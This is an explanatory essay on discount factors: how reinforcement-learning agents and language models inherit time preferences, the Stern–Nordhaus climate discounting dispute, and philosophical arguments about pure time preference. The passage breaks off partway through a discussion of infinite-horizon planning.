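# The discount factor as a value judgment inherited by AI agents

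## What is a discount factor, and what does it measure?

A discount factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the value of a benefit once for every period of delay. With a factor of 0.95 per year, a benefit worth 100 today is worth 95 if it arrives next year, 90.25 the year after, and about 60 if it takes ten years. Economists, who often write the factor as β, use it to describe how people save and to work out how much a government should spend now for future benefits. Researchers in artificial intelligence write it as γ (gamma) and use it when they train systems by reward. Both fields use the same arithmetic, but they often choose the factor's value for very different reasons.

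A discount factor can also be expressed as a discount rate, a percentage per period. A rate r corresponds to a factor of 1/(1+r), so a rate of 5% gives a factor of about 0.952, and a factor of 0.99 gives a rate of about 1.01%. Small differences in the rate compound over time. At 1% per year, a benefit a century away keeps 37% of its weight, compared with about 5% at a rate of 3% and less than 1% at a rate of 5%.

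A discount factor measures the rate of exchange between consumption at different dates. *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic debate, defines the discount factor for a later date as the most consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit of consumption at that date. Consumption here means roughly what people buy and use. Greaves distinguishes this factor from a discount factor on wellbeing itself. A planner can count everyone's wellbeing equally, whenever they live, and still discount their consumption, for instance because later people will be richer and an extra dollar will benefit them less.

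### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The standard method, exponential discounting, applies the same factor γ in every period, so a benefit D periods away has a weight of γ^D. People mostly do not discount this way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews decades of experiments. In one, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 for a wait of one month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

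Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and shallower over long ones. A common formula for the weight is 1/(1+kD), where D is the delay and k sets the steepness. Under this formula, the same person can prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If k is 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2, or about $92, which is less than $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7, or about $14.30, while $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, or about $15.30, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. An exponential discounter can't make both choices, because each extra day reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. They would choose the $110 in both cases if their daily discount factor were above 0.909, and the $100 in both if it were lower.

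A person is time-consistent if the plan they judge best today is still the one they judge best later, provided they learn nothing new. The hyperbolic discounter is not time-consistent, because they plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 on day 30. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) credits the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, the exponential is the only time-consistent one. This is a weak argument for exponential discounting, because someone who values a benefit 90% less for each day of delay is also time-consistent, yet would almost never save for anything.

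The evidence on people also has gaps. Frederick and colleagues note that people in the reversal experiments answered both questions at the same time, so the claim that they would switch on day 30 is an inference. The fall in measured rates comes mostly from short delays. Frederick and colleagues found no sign of a further decline among studies with average horizons longer than a year.

### Agents, rewards and episodes

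Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Its basic vocabulary is in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, part of the field's standard textbook. The agent is the learner and decision maker. At each time step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that takes it from situations to actions. An episode is one bounded run, such as a game of chess, after which everything resets. Training tries to increase the return, the sum of rewards from some point onward, with each one weighted by its delay:

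G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, meaning that it counts only the next reward, while an agent with γ = 1 counts all rewards equally.

Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing before it. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, getting out on the tenth step gives a return of about 0.91, and getting out on the fiftieth gives about 0.61. With γ = 1, both routes give a return of 1, so the agent has no reason to hurry. The discount factor alone can therefore make an agent hurry. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that every wasted step acts as a penalty under discounting.

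Limiting the length of an episode also discounts the future, because a reward that would arrive after the last step adds nothing to the return, however large it is. In an episode of 200 steps with γ = 1, rewards up to step 200 get full weight and later rewards get none.

### Why the time unit matters

A discount factor applies per period, and in reinforcement learning the period is one step. Sutton and Barto stress that steps can be any successive stages of decision, not necessarily fixed intervals of real time. A decision can be as small as what voltage to apply to a robot's motor or as large as whether to go to graduate school. We therefore can't tell from γ how patient an agent is in days or years unless we also know how long a step lasts.

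With γ = 0.99, a common value, the weight of a reward halves after ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69, steps. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses this halving point to measure how far ahead an agent effectively looks. The more usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps here. It equals the sum of all the weights, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, so an endless stream of rewards of 1 has a total value of 100. Rewards beyond either point still count, and a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

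| Length of one step | Weight halves after | Effective horizon | Weight left on a reward one year away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 seconds | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | practically zero |
| 1 hour | 3 days | 4 days | practically zero |
| 1 day | 69 days | 100 days | about 2.6% |
| 1 month | 6 years | 8 years | 89% |
| 1 year | 69 years | 100 years | 99% |

The discount factor is 0.99 in every row. With one-day steps, this amounts to an annual discount rate of roughly 3,800%. An agent that acts once a day would need a discount factor of about 0.99992 to match an annual rate of 3%.

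The shortest step in the table, 0.133 seconds of play, comes from OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a discount factor of 0.9993 gave it a horizon of about 180 seconds. A reward half an hour away would have carried less than one ten-thousandth of its full weight. When the developers resumed training with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, the agent won more often, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

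Some engineers choose the span of physical time over which rewards should matter, then calculate γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a study of agents that control a simulated rocket engine, takes this approach. With a span of 100 time units and a decision every 10 units, γ is 0.9. If the agent made a decision every unit, γ would need to be 0.99 to cover the same span.

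### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. This stage uses no reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that a model fresh from pretraining tends simply to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones.

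Developers then usually train the model on example instructions with good responses, and after that on human ratings. Commonly, people pick the better of two responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers later added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, where the reward depends on whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this is now the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

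*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement-learning terms to language models. An action is the next token, an episode is a whole response, and the reward typically comes once, at the end. The discount factor is commonly 1 because every response has a finite length. In this standard setup, the end of the episode sets the time limit.

Finally, the model is deployed. As an agent, it can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes training, when a system's parameters change, from deployment, when they usually stay fixed. A deployed agent may sign a contract or choose a pension fund, and the results can arrive years later, too late for any reward to correct the agent.

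An AI agent could acquire a preference about time at more than one of these stages. Human writing contains many examples of people choosing whether to wait. Raters usually judge a response when they read it rather than after living with the advice for a year, and task training uses episodes that end.

### Four reasons to give later benefits less weight

A discount factor is a single number, but people may have quite different reasons for it.

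Expected growth is one reason to discount future benefits. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about twice as rich in 35 years, and an extra $100 will probably improve their lives less than it would now. Timing matters here only because wealth changes over time. If people expected to become poorer, the same argument would favour later benefits.

Another is the risk that the benefit never comes. The payer may go bankrupt, or the recipient may die. A 1% chance per year of losing the benefit multiplies its expected value by 0.99 per year, exactly as a discount factor of 0.99 would. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can produce something like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the yearly chance of loss is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. The average weight after one year is 0.945, which implies a discount rate of 5.8% a year. After fifty years the average weight is about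 0.305, which implies only 2.4% a year, because a benefit that survives that long almost certainly faced the lower risk. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the hyperbolic formula itself from a spread of such risks, and argue that much apparent impatience is a sensible response to circumstances.

Opportunity cost depends on what else one could do with the resource. At 5% interest, $95.24 today becomes $100 in a year, so nobody with access to that interest should pay more than $95.24 now for a safe $100 next year. This reasoning works for money, but it is much less clear that it works for an hour of pain, which can't be invested to earn interest.

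The last of the four reasons is pure time preference. Someone has a pure time preference if they count one person's hour of pain in fifty years for less than another person's hour of the same pain this year, even when both hours are certain, the two people are equally well off, and no investment could soften either. This is the only one of the four reasons that is a judgment about time itself. The others rest on facts about growth, danger and returns, together with some view of how much money matters to the rich and the poor.

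Official discount rates usually combine these reasons. The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, adds a term for discounting wellbeing, ρ, to a term for growth, ηg. *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, a report for HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, treats pure time preference as only one component of ρ. An observer also can't easily separate the reasons by watching what people choose. Someone who takes $100 now over $110 next month may distrust the payer, have rent due, or simply care less about next month. Tannira and Bettencourt show that, in their model, a reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on choices as steeper discounting. Frederick and colleagues therefore use "time discounting" for caring less about a later consequence for any reason, and reserve "time preference" for preferring to have utility sooner.

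### When a technical setting acts as a judgment

According to Rawat, economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a tuning parameter for the user to choose. These researchers have good mathematical and practical reasons to set it below 1. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* says that the factor should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it generally makes training more stable, even when the real objective includes no discounting. An engineer can therefore lower it without holding any view on how much future rewards matter.

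A discount factor chosen to keep training stable can still have the effect of a value judgment. For example, an agent that looks after a block of flats might act once a day and maximise its return with γ = 0.99. A roof repair would cost 1 today and prevent damage costing 30 a year from now. The agent gives that damage a weight of 2.6%, which makes it worth about 0.77. This is less than the cost of the repair, so the agent leaves the roof alone and next year's tenants live with the leak.

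The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the exponential model of discounting in 1937, but he called its central assumption "completely arbitrary" and denied that the model had any connection with welfare. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists nonetheless adopted it almost at once, including as a standard for judging public policy. They did so largely because it was simple and resembled the formula for compound interest.

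The question for AI agents is whether a discount factor or time limit that developers choose for technical convenience acts as a judgment about whose benefits count, and when. For the imaginary caretaker, the answer follows from arithmetic because it maximises its return exactly. A language model is not guaranteed to do that. It is trained on a great deal of human writing about waiting before it receives any reward, and what it learns from an episode that ends after one response may or may not carry over to a task that lasts a year.

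## Why did Stern and Nordhaus choose such different discount rates?

Economists have already argued publicly about how far a discount rate is a value judgment. The argument was over climate change, where the costs of action fall now and many of the benefits arrive a century or more later. The Stern Review, published in 2006 by a team under Nicholas Stern, then head of the British Government Economic Service, concluded that it was worth spending about 1% of world output a year to cut greenhouse gas emissions, starting at once. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had worked on the problem for three decades, recommended a much slower start, with controls that tighten over time.

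The two sides also priced the damage from a ton of carbon very differently. In *Accounting for well-being*, the Cambridge economist Dasgupta (2006) gives the figures as about $310 in the Stern Review and about $13 in Nordhaus's model, DICE. Using the Review's rate of pure time preference, which reflects how to weigh future people's wellbeing, in DICE raised the price more than elevenfold, to about $150, with no change to the climate science. Adding a somewhat gloomier worst case raised it to $400, above the Review's own figure.

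### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Stern and Nordhaus both used the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg, which comes from a framework Frank Ramsey proposed in 1928. The rule gives how much people must gain next year to make it worthwhile to give up a little consumption today.

Suppose the average person consumes c₀ this year and c₁ next year. Write u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra wellbeing that one more dollar brings to someone who already consumes c. Giving up a dollar today costs u′(c₀). Getting 1 + r dollars next year adds (1 + r)u′(c₁), and a planner with pure time preference ρ divides that gain by 1 + ρ because it comes a year later. The planner is indifferent when the loss equals the gain:

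u′(c₀) = (1 + r) u′(c₁) / (1 + ρ)

Solving for the rate gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × u′(c₀) / u′(c₁)

The next step needs an assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The usual one is that marginal utility is proportional to 1/c^η, so a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about η percent. If consumption grows at a rate g, then c₁ is (1 + g) times c₀, and the ratio of the two marginal utilities is (1 + g)^η. Therefore

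1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η

When ρ and g are small, this is approximately the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + ηg. With ρ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at 2%, the full expression gives 5.6% and the Ramsey rule gives 5.5%. The derivation holds only for small transfers. It values one more dollar for people whose consumption is already known, so it can't value a disaster that changes how much they have to begin with.

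Growth is the factual term of the three on the right of the rule, though nobody knows what it will be a century from now. Pure time preference (ρ) is an ethical choice, but the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year also has a factual basis. It allows for the chance, nearly 10% over a century, that humanity dies out and the later benefits reach nobody. Members of Stern's team and the modeller Chris Hope replied to the Review's critics in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007). They point out that someone who shares the astronomer Martin Rees's view that humanity has an even chance of surviving the century would use 0.7%.

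The elasticity η is harder to classify because it describes how fast money loses value to a person who gets richer, how much a planner dislikes inequality, and how much people dislike risk. The standard model requires one number for all three, although Dietz and colleagues say the evidence on them can conflict.

They illustrate the inequality part with two people, one of whom has five times the resources of the other. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to the poorer person, so a transfer from rich to poor would be justified even if 95% of the money were lost on the way. If η is 1, the dollar is worth five times as much, and the transfer is justified only if less than 80% is lost. Applied across time, the same aversion to inequality usually favours the present, because people in the next century will be richer than people today if growth continues.

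### From 1.4% to 5.5%

The Stern Review's main case used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of about 1.3% a year, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus had for some years used a ρ that began at 3% and fell to about 1% over three centuries, also with η = 1. In his 2007 reply to Stern, he used ρ = 1.5% and η = 2, which give a discount rate of 5.5% when growth is 2%. Nordhaus argued in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) that Stern's case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on combining a near-zero rate of pure time preference with a particular utility function.

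Over a century the difference is enormous. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $247,000 today at 1.4%, and about $4,100 at 5.5%. These figures use continuous discounting, the convention that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman uses in his article on the dispute. The yearly formula 1/(1+r) gives about $249,000 and $4,700. Changing the assumptions separately shows how much each one contributes:

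| Assumptions | ρ | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $247,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's ρ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $61,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $67,000 |
| Stern with both | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $17,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,100 |

Much of the moral argument was about ρ, but ρ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and η and growth account for the rest. Stern's side also found that η mattered about as much as ρ in its own climate model. In the main case, unchecked climate change did as much harm as a permanent loss of about 11% of consumption per person. Raising ρ to 1.5% cut that loss by 7.8 percentage points, and raising η to 2 cut it by 7.5.

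Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reduces the policy question to one calculation, in which the world can spend 1% of its output now to prevent damage of 5% of output a century later. If output grows at rate g and the planner discounts at rate r, the ratio of benefits to costs is 5 × e^(100(g − r)). Stern's values give a ratio of 4.5, which clearly justifies the spending. Weitzman then tries what he takes to be conventional values, a "trio of twos" with ρ at 2%, g at 2% and η at 2, which give a discount rate of 6%. The ratio falls to about 0.1, so the same spending is no longer justified.

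Under Stern's choice of η = 1, the gap between r and g always equals ρ, whatever the growth rate. Stern set ρ at only 0.1%, so 1% of output is worth almost the same in any year. If everyone lost a fixed percentage of their consumption for ever, and the population stayed constant, half of the loss's total weight would fall more than 690 years from now. Dietz and colleagues accept that these values put a strong weight on distant damage, and that the infinite sum of future wellbeing only just converges. They add that many people might think this weight appropriate, while others might not.

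### Ethics or markets

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about how to choose a discount rate. On the prescriptive view, a planner should decide how much weight later people's interests deserve, choose ρ and η accordingly, and calculate the rate from them. On the descriptive view, the rate should match the one people reveal when they save, borrow and invest. Stern took the first approach and Nordhaus mostly the second. Nordhaus had already had the same dispute with William Cline in the early 1990s. Cline's values (ρ = 0, η = 1.5 and growth of 1%) gave a discount rate of 1.5%.

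One argument for the descriptive view, made by Weitzman, is that economists are supposed to know the difference between their own preferences and other people's. He accuses Cline and Stern of deciding like philosopher-kings that ρ should be about zero, without seriously trying to find out what value the public's own saving implies. A government that imposed a discount rate of 1.4% on citizens who behave as if theirs were 6% would be overruling them.

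Stern's side replied that no market asks the relevant question. When someone borrows at 6% to buy a car, they are trading their own present against their own future. They aren't deciding, together with everyone else alive, what to leave to people who will be born in 2100 and can't bid in today's markets. Pure time preference applied across generations is, in the words of Dietz and colleagues, "discrimination by date of birth". At ρ = 2%, someone born in 2008 has about half the ethical weight of someone born in 1973. (Whether any argument could justify such a difference is the subject of the next section.)

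This reply is strong against the idea that people's saving shows what they think they owe to later generations. But opportunity cost is another argument for using market rates, and it doesn't depend on what savers think. At a return of 5.5%, $4,100 invested today grows to $1 million in a century. A government that spends $100,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century would therefore leave future people worse off than if it had invested the money, which would grow to about $24 million. Even a planner with ρ = 0 should prefer to invest. Dasgupta describes a similar argument in Nordhaus's work, that it is both fairer and more efficient to build up physical and human capital first and spend more on the climate later.

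This argument has to be answered on the facts. Dietz and colleagues doubt that anyone can know returns will stay at even 3% or 4% over such a long period. Past private returns may also overstate what investment earns for society as a whole, since some of the profit came from damaging the climate without paying for it. Some climate damage is irreversible, so a later generation may be unable to undo it even with a large fund. The fund would also have to last through a century of governments and then reach the people who were harmed. Where these problems don't arise, the argument seems right, and it is a good reason to compare any long-term project with other ways of helping the same people.

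Another difficulty for the descriptive view is that markets don't offer a single rate. Inflation-protected 50-year British government bonds were paying 0.4% a year at the time. Weitzman puts the long-run real return at about 1% on short-term US government debt and about 7% on shares. The appropriate rate for cutting emissions depends on how its benefits vary with the economy. If they are greatest when the economy is doing well, as with shares, 7% is appropriate. If they are unrelated to the state of the economy, 1% is appropriate.

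Most climate models assume that damage is a percentage of output, which makes the benefits of preventing it rise and fall with the economy. Weitzman thinks this assumption was largely a historical accident. Warming mostly affects farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which may have little to do with progress in computing or pharmaceuticals. When he gives the safe and the risky return equal weight, by averaging their discount factors over a century, he gets a discount rate of 1.7%, which is close to Stern's 1.4% but comes entirely from market returns.

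The Ramsey rule also fits market data poorly. When Weitzman adds ordinary year-to-year variation in growth to his trio of twos, the model predicts a safe return of 5.9% and a return on shares of 6%. The predicted return on shares is reasonable, but the safe return is almost five percentage points too high. Economists call these mismatches the risk-free rate puzzle and the equity premium puzzle, and had not agreed on a solution after thousands of articles. An economist who wants to infer ρ and η from market returns therefore has to choose first which return the model should match.

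### Would Stern's values require absurd saving?

Dasgupta and Weitzman both tested Stern's values on a different decision, namely how much a society should save. Imagine a family that lives on for ever, earns a constant return r on its wealth and saves a share s of its income. Its consumption grows at g = sr. Substituting this into the Ramsey rule gives r = ρ + ηsr, and so

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

At a return of 4%, with ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, the family should save 97.5% of its income. Britain was saving about 15%. Dasgupta calls the result "patently absurd" because the present generation would have to impoverish itself for descendants who will be far richer. He agrees with Stern that wellbeing should count about equally whenever it occurs, and he has little problem with a ρ of 0.1%. But he rejects η = 1 on ethical grounds, because he thinks it treats the distribution of wellbeing among people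 as if it hardly mattered.

Dietz and colleagues answer that the result depends on the model's assumption of no technical progress. Better technology makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves for them. Extra saving then does less good, so the optimal amount of saving is much lower.

The critics' own values also do badly on the saving test. At the same 4% return, Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% and η of 2 imply that people should save 31% of their income, about twice what Britain saved. If only η were raised, as Dasgupta prefers, it would have to reach 6.5 to bring saving down to 15%, which is above Weitzman's plausible range of 1 to 4. The test does show that ρ = 0.1% and η = 1 can't be a general guide to how much to save in so simple an economy. But since none of the proposed values comes close to matching real behaviour, the problem may be more with the model than with anyone's ethics.

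### When a higher η makes the future matter more

Dasgupta points out that a higher η, meaning a stronger dislike of inequality, could make a planner care either less or more about climate change. It gives less weight to later generations if they are richer than people today, but if there is some chance that they will be poorer, it gives more weight to helping them in that case. Dasgupta criticises the Stern Review for not reporting how its results changed with η, though the Stern team added such an analysis in a postscript.

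The table below shows the size of this effect for a guaranteed benefit of $1 million in 100 years, with ρ = 0.1%. In the middle column, consumption is certain to grow by 2% a year. In the right-hand column, there is a 1% chance that it instead shrinks by 1% a year for the whole century.

| η | Value today if growth is certain | Value today with a 1% chance of decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $122,000 | $146,000 |
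| 2 | $17,000 | $83,000 |
| 3 | $2,200 | $184,000 |

When growth is certain, each increase in η makes the benefit look much less valuable. But with a 1% chance of decline, raising η from 2 to 3 more than doubles the benefit's value. Nearly all of that value comes from the 1% case, in which people are poor and an extra dollar matters a great deal to them.

Weitzman bases his own position on this kind of risk. In his reading of the climate science of 2007, there was about a 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century. He argues that nobody can estimate the probabilities of such extremes precisely from experience, because they are rare by definition. In the standard model, if the planner has to estimate the average and spread of growth from limited data, very bad outcomes become likely enough that the expected value of an extra unit of safe consumption is infinite. An infinite value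 is no practical help in deciding how much to spend, and Weitzman admits that economists lack an agreed framework for such cases. He concludes from this result that the analysis should focus on disasters and treat spending on emissions cuts as insurance.

He therefore thinks Stern may have been right for the wrong reasons. In his view, Stern's team worried about catastrophe but had no place for it in the standard model, so they accounted for it by using unusually low values of ρ and η. He would have preferred them to argue from catastrophe directly. He recommended steadily increasing emission cuts and seriously researching early warning signs, followed by an all-out effort later if the evidence called for one.

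Dietz and colleagues deny that their case rested on the choice of discount rate. They say their main argument was the detailed account of physical risks, and that the economic model was supplementary. They also agree with Weitzman about how much uncertainty matters. When they replaced the full range of outcomes in their model with a single best guess for each quantity, the estimated loss fell by 7.6 percentage points, about as much as when they changed ρ or η. A planner who used Stern's ethics but ignored the chance of disaster would have come much closer to Nordhaus's conclusion.

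### What experts recommend

The dispute did not show how typical either side was. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje addressed this in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018) by surveying more than 200 experts, mostly economists who had published on discounting. They asked separately about pure time preference, the elasticity η, growth, returns on capital and the social discount rate itself, to see where the disagreement came from.

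The median answer for pure time preference was 0.5% a year and the mean was 1.1%. The most common answer was zero and the highest was 8%. For the long-term social discount rate, the median was 2%, with answers from 0% to 10%. More than three quarters of the experts gave an acceptable range that included 2%. On this evidence, Stern's ρ was less eccentric than Weitzman had suggested, and the median recommended rate was much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%.

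Most of the experts recommended a rate that differed from the one the Ramsey rule would give from their own answers. They evidently considered other things too, such as risk or the limits of the model, so the median of 2% is not the output of an agreed formula. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), a later study by the same four researchers, compared the two groups. Their answers supported similar climate policies for different reasons, which suggests that people can agree on a number without agreeing on the ethics behind it.

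### The rates governments use

Britain's official rate comes from the Ramsey rule. In 2003 the Treasury set it at 3.5%, using a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. Only 0.5 points of that ρ are pure time preference. The remaining 1 point covers the risk of catastrophe and similar dangers. The rate falls to 3% for effects more than 30 years away, to 2.5% after 75 years, and further after that. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public projects, kept this schedule, which makes $1 million in 100 years worth about $51,000 today.

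American practice has been closer to the descriptive view. In Circular A-4, the White House budget office tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. In the 2003 version, it asked them to use both 3%, based on the return on long-term government bonds, and 7%, based on the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a single rate of 2%, and with lower rates for the distant future. The 2% was also based on government bonds, whose returns had fallen since 2003, and this fall is why regulators gave more weight to future people.

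On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. At a flat 2% discount rate, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today. At 3% it is worth about $52,000, and at 7% about $1,150.

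## Is there a good reason to value a benefit less because it comes later?

Growth and interest rates explain part of the spread between official discount rates, and economists can look for evidence about both. Pure time preference, ρ, is harder to settle with evidence. Even a ρ of 1% a year makes one death in Cleopatra's reign outweigh more than 700 million deaths today.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) says that economists have tended to favour a positive ρ and philosophers have tended to insist on zero, though it admits that this is a wild generalisation.

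### The case for zero

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that from an impartial point of view "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". He made an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether there will be any later people. Someone who thinks a headache matters as much in Leeds as in Lagos needs a special reason to think it matters less in 2126, and it is hard to see how the date alone could be that reason.

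Several economists treated impatience as a mistake. Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination". In 1948, Roy Harrod called time preference a "polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". These remarks explain why people discount more than they show that discounting is wrong, and they wouldn't persuade someone who had imagined the future vividly and still cared less about it.

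The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued the case more fully in "Against the Social Discount Rate" (1992). In an example that Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, takes up, they ask how anyone could justify your dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. They also say that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The yearly formula gives about 285 million, and passes a billion after roughly 425 years, but the point survives.)

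Cowen and Parfit then argue that each of the usual reasons for discounting concerns something that only tends to go along with time. For example, distant effects are often less certain, but then a planner should discount uncertain effects whenever they occur. We can predict that buried nuclear waste will still be dangerous in 500 years, but we may not be able to predict the effect of next spring's tax cut. The harms Parfit had in mind in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* included accidental deaths from escaped radiation.

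The Ramsey rule already has a separate term for growth, so a planner who also raises ρ because later people will be richer counts growth twice. The interest that money can earn is a reason to discount later money, but not later wellbeing, which can't be invested.

Cowen and Parfit reject three other arguments in the same way: that a zero discount rate demands too much sacrifice, that people may favour those close to them, and that governments should follow public opinion. There is more to be said for all three.

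### Extinction risk

Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty is the reason the Stern Review used a ρ of 0.1% and not zero. If humanity has a probability h of dying out in any given year, a planner who values all dates equally and wants the highest expected wellbeing adds up

U₀ + (1 − h)U₁ + (1 − h)²U₂ + …

where U is the wellbeing people will have in each year if they exist. As with any constant risk, the weights are the same as those of a planner who is certain of survival but impatient.

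Even so, the hazard rate h is a belief, whereas ρ is a preference. Astronomers could show that h is too high by finding fewer dangerous asteroids than expected, but no such discovery could show that someone's ρ is too high. The two also lead to different actions. If h is constant at 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, and a programme that halved the risk would double that. A planner whose weights are the same but come entirely from ρ has no risk to reduce, and so no reason to pay for the programme.

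The Stern Review and the British Treasury include h in ρ, which makes a forecast look like a moral judgment. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* uses probability alone to defend a positive discount rate on wellbeing, and concludes that this rate would usually be lower than the rates economists infer from behaviour. Sidgwick could have accepted that defence without changing his view about time.

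### How much would the present have to save?

Savings grow, so a planner who counts later people equally may ask people alive now to save a great deal. Ramsey noticed this in his own theory. Under his rule, the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between current wellbeing and the highest attainable level, which he called Bliss.

He illustrated it with a family that has an income of £500 a year. If the family spends £200, its wellbeing on his scale is 3, and Bliss is 8, so the gap is 5. An extra pound at that level of spending adds about 1/60 of a unit. The family should save £300, because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that 60% of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest saving.

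The simple economy of the previous section, in which the best saving rate is (r − ρ)/(ηr), gives similar results. When ρ is zero, the best saving rate is 1/η, whatever the return on savings. The table uses a return of 5%.

| η | Saving if ρ = 0 | Saving if ρ = 1% | Saving if ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 20% |

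The 100% makes no sense even within the model, because a family that always saves everything never consumes anything.

Koopmans's view in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965) was that nobody should choose a discount rate before working out what it implies. In his growth model, zero was the lowest discount rate (ρ) for which a best plan exists, but that result applied to wellbeing per head. Treating people equally can be even more demanding than treating dates equally. If the population is growing and the planner gives weight to its size, the future counts for more each year, and it is always better to put off enjoying the savings a little longer, so no best plan exists at a rate of zero.

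Kenneth Arrow gave a simple version of the objection in 1999. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose people alive now can give up one unit of wellbeing to add 0.001 of a unit to every later year, forever. With ρ at zero, the total gain is infinite, so they should accept, and should keep accepting similar offers until they have almost nothing left. With ρ at 0.1%, the gain is worth exactly one unit, and at 1% it is worth a tenth of a unit, so they can refuse. Arrow thought it reasonable in itself to treat all generations alike, but he also thought that morality can't require any generation to save so much, and that people may give their own interests some priority.

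Cowen and Parfit reply that if a sacrifice is too great, the planner should limit the sacrifice. This seems right, because a discount rate is a clumsy way to impose a limit. In the table, a ρ of 1% still leaves the family saving 80% of its income when η is 1. Yet the same 1% gives people 500 years away only 0.7% of the weight of people today, even where protecting them would require almost no sacrifice. People who think the rich needn't give nearly everything to the world's poor usually say that duties have limits, not that a poor person's hunger is less bad.

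Discounting can also have bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model economy that needs both machinery and a resource that runs out. If ρ is positive, the best plan lets consumption fall towards zero in the long run, whereas consumption rises indefinitely if ρ is zero.

### What Koopmans and Diamond proved

Arrow's example relies on a future that never ends, and such a future causes problems for a zero discount rate even when nobody can save or invest. The mathematician David Gale's example is a cake that neither grows nor spoils and has to feed every generation forever. An extra slice matters less to people who already have plenty, so the planner can improve any unequal division by moving cake to a generation with less. Only an equal division could therefore be best. But an equal share among infinitely many generations is nothing, which is the worst plan, so no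 best plan exists.

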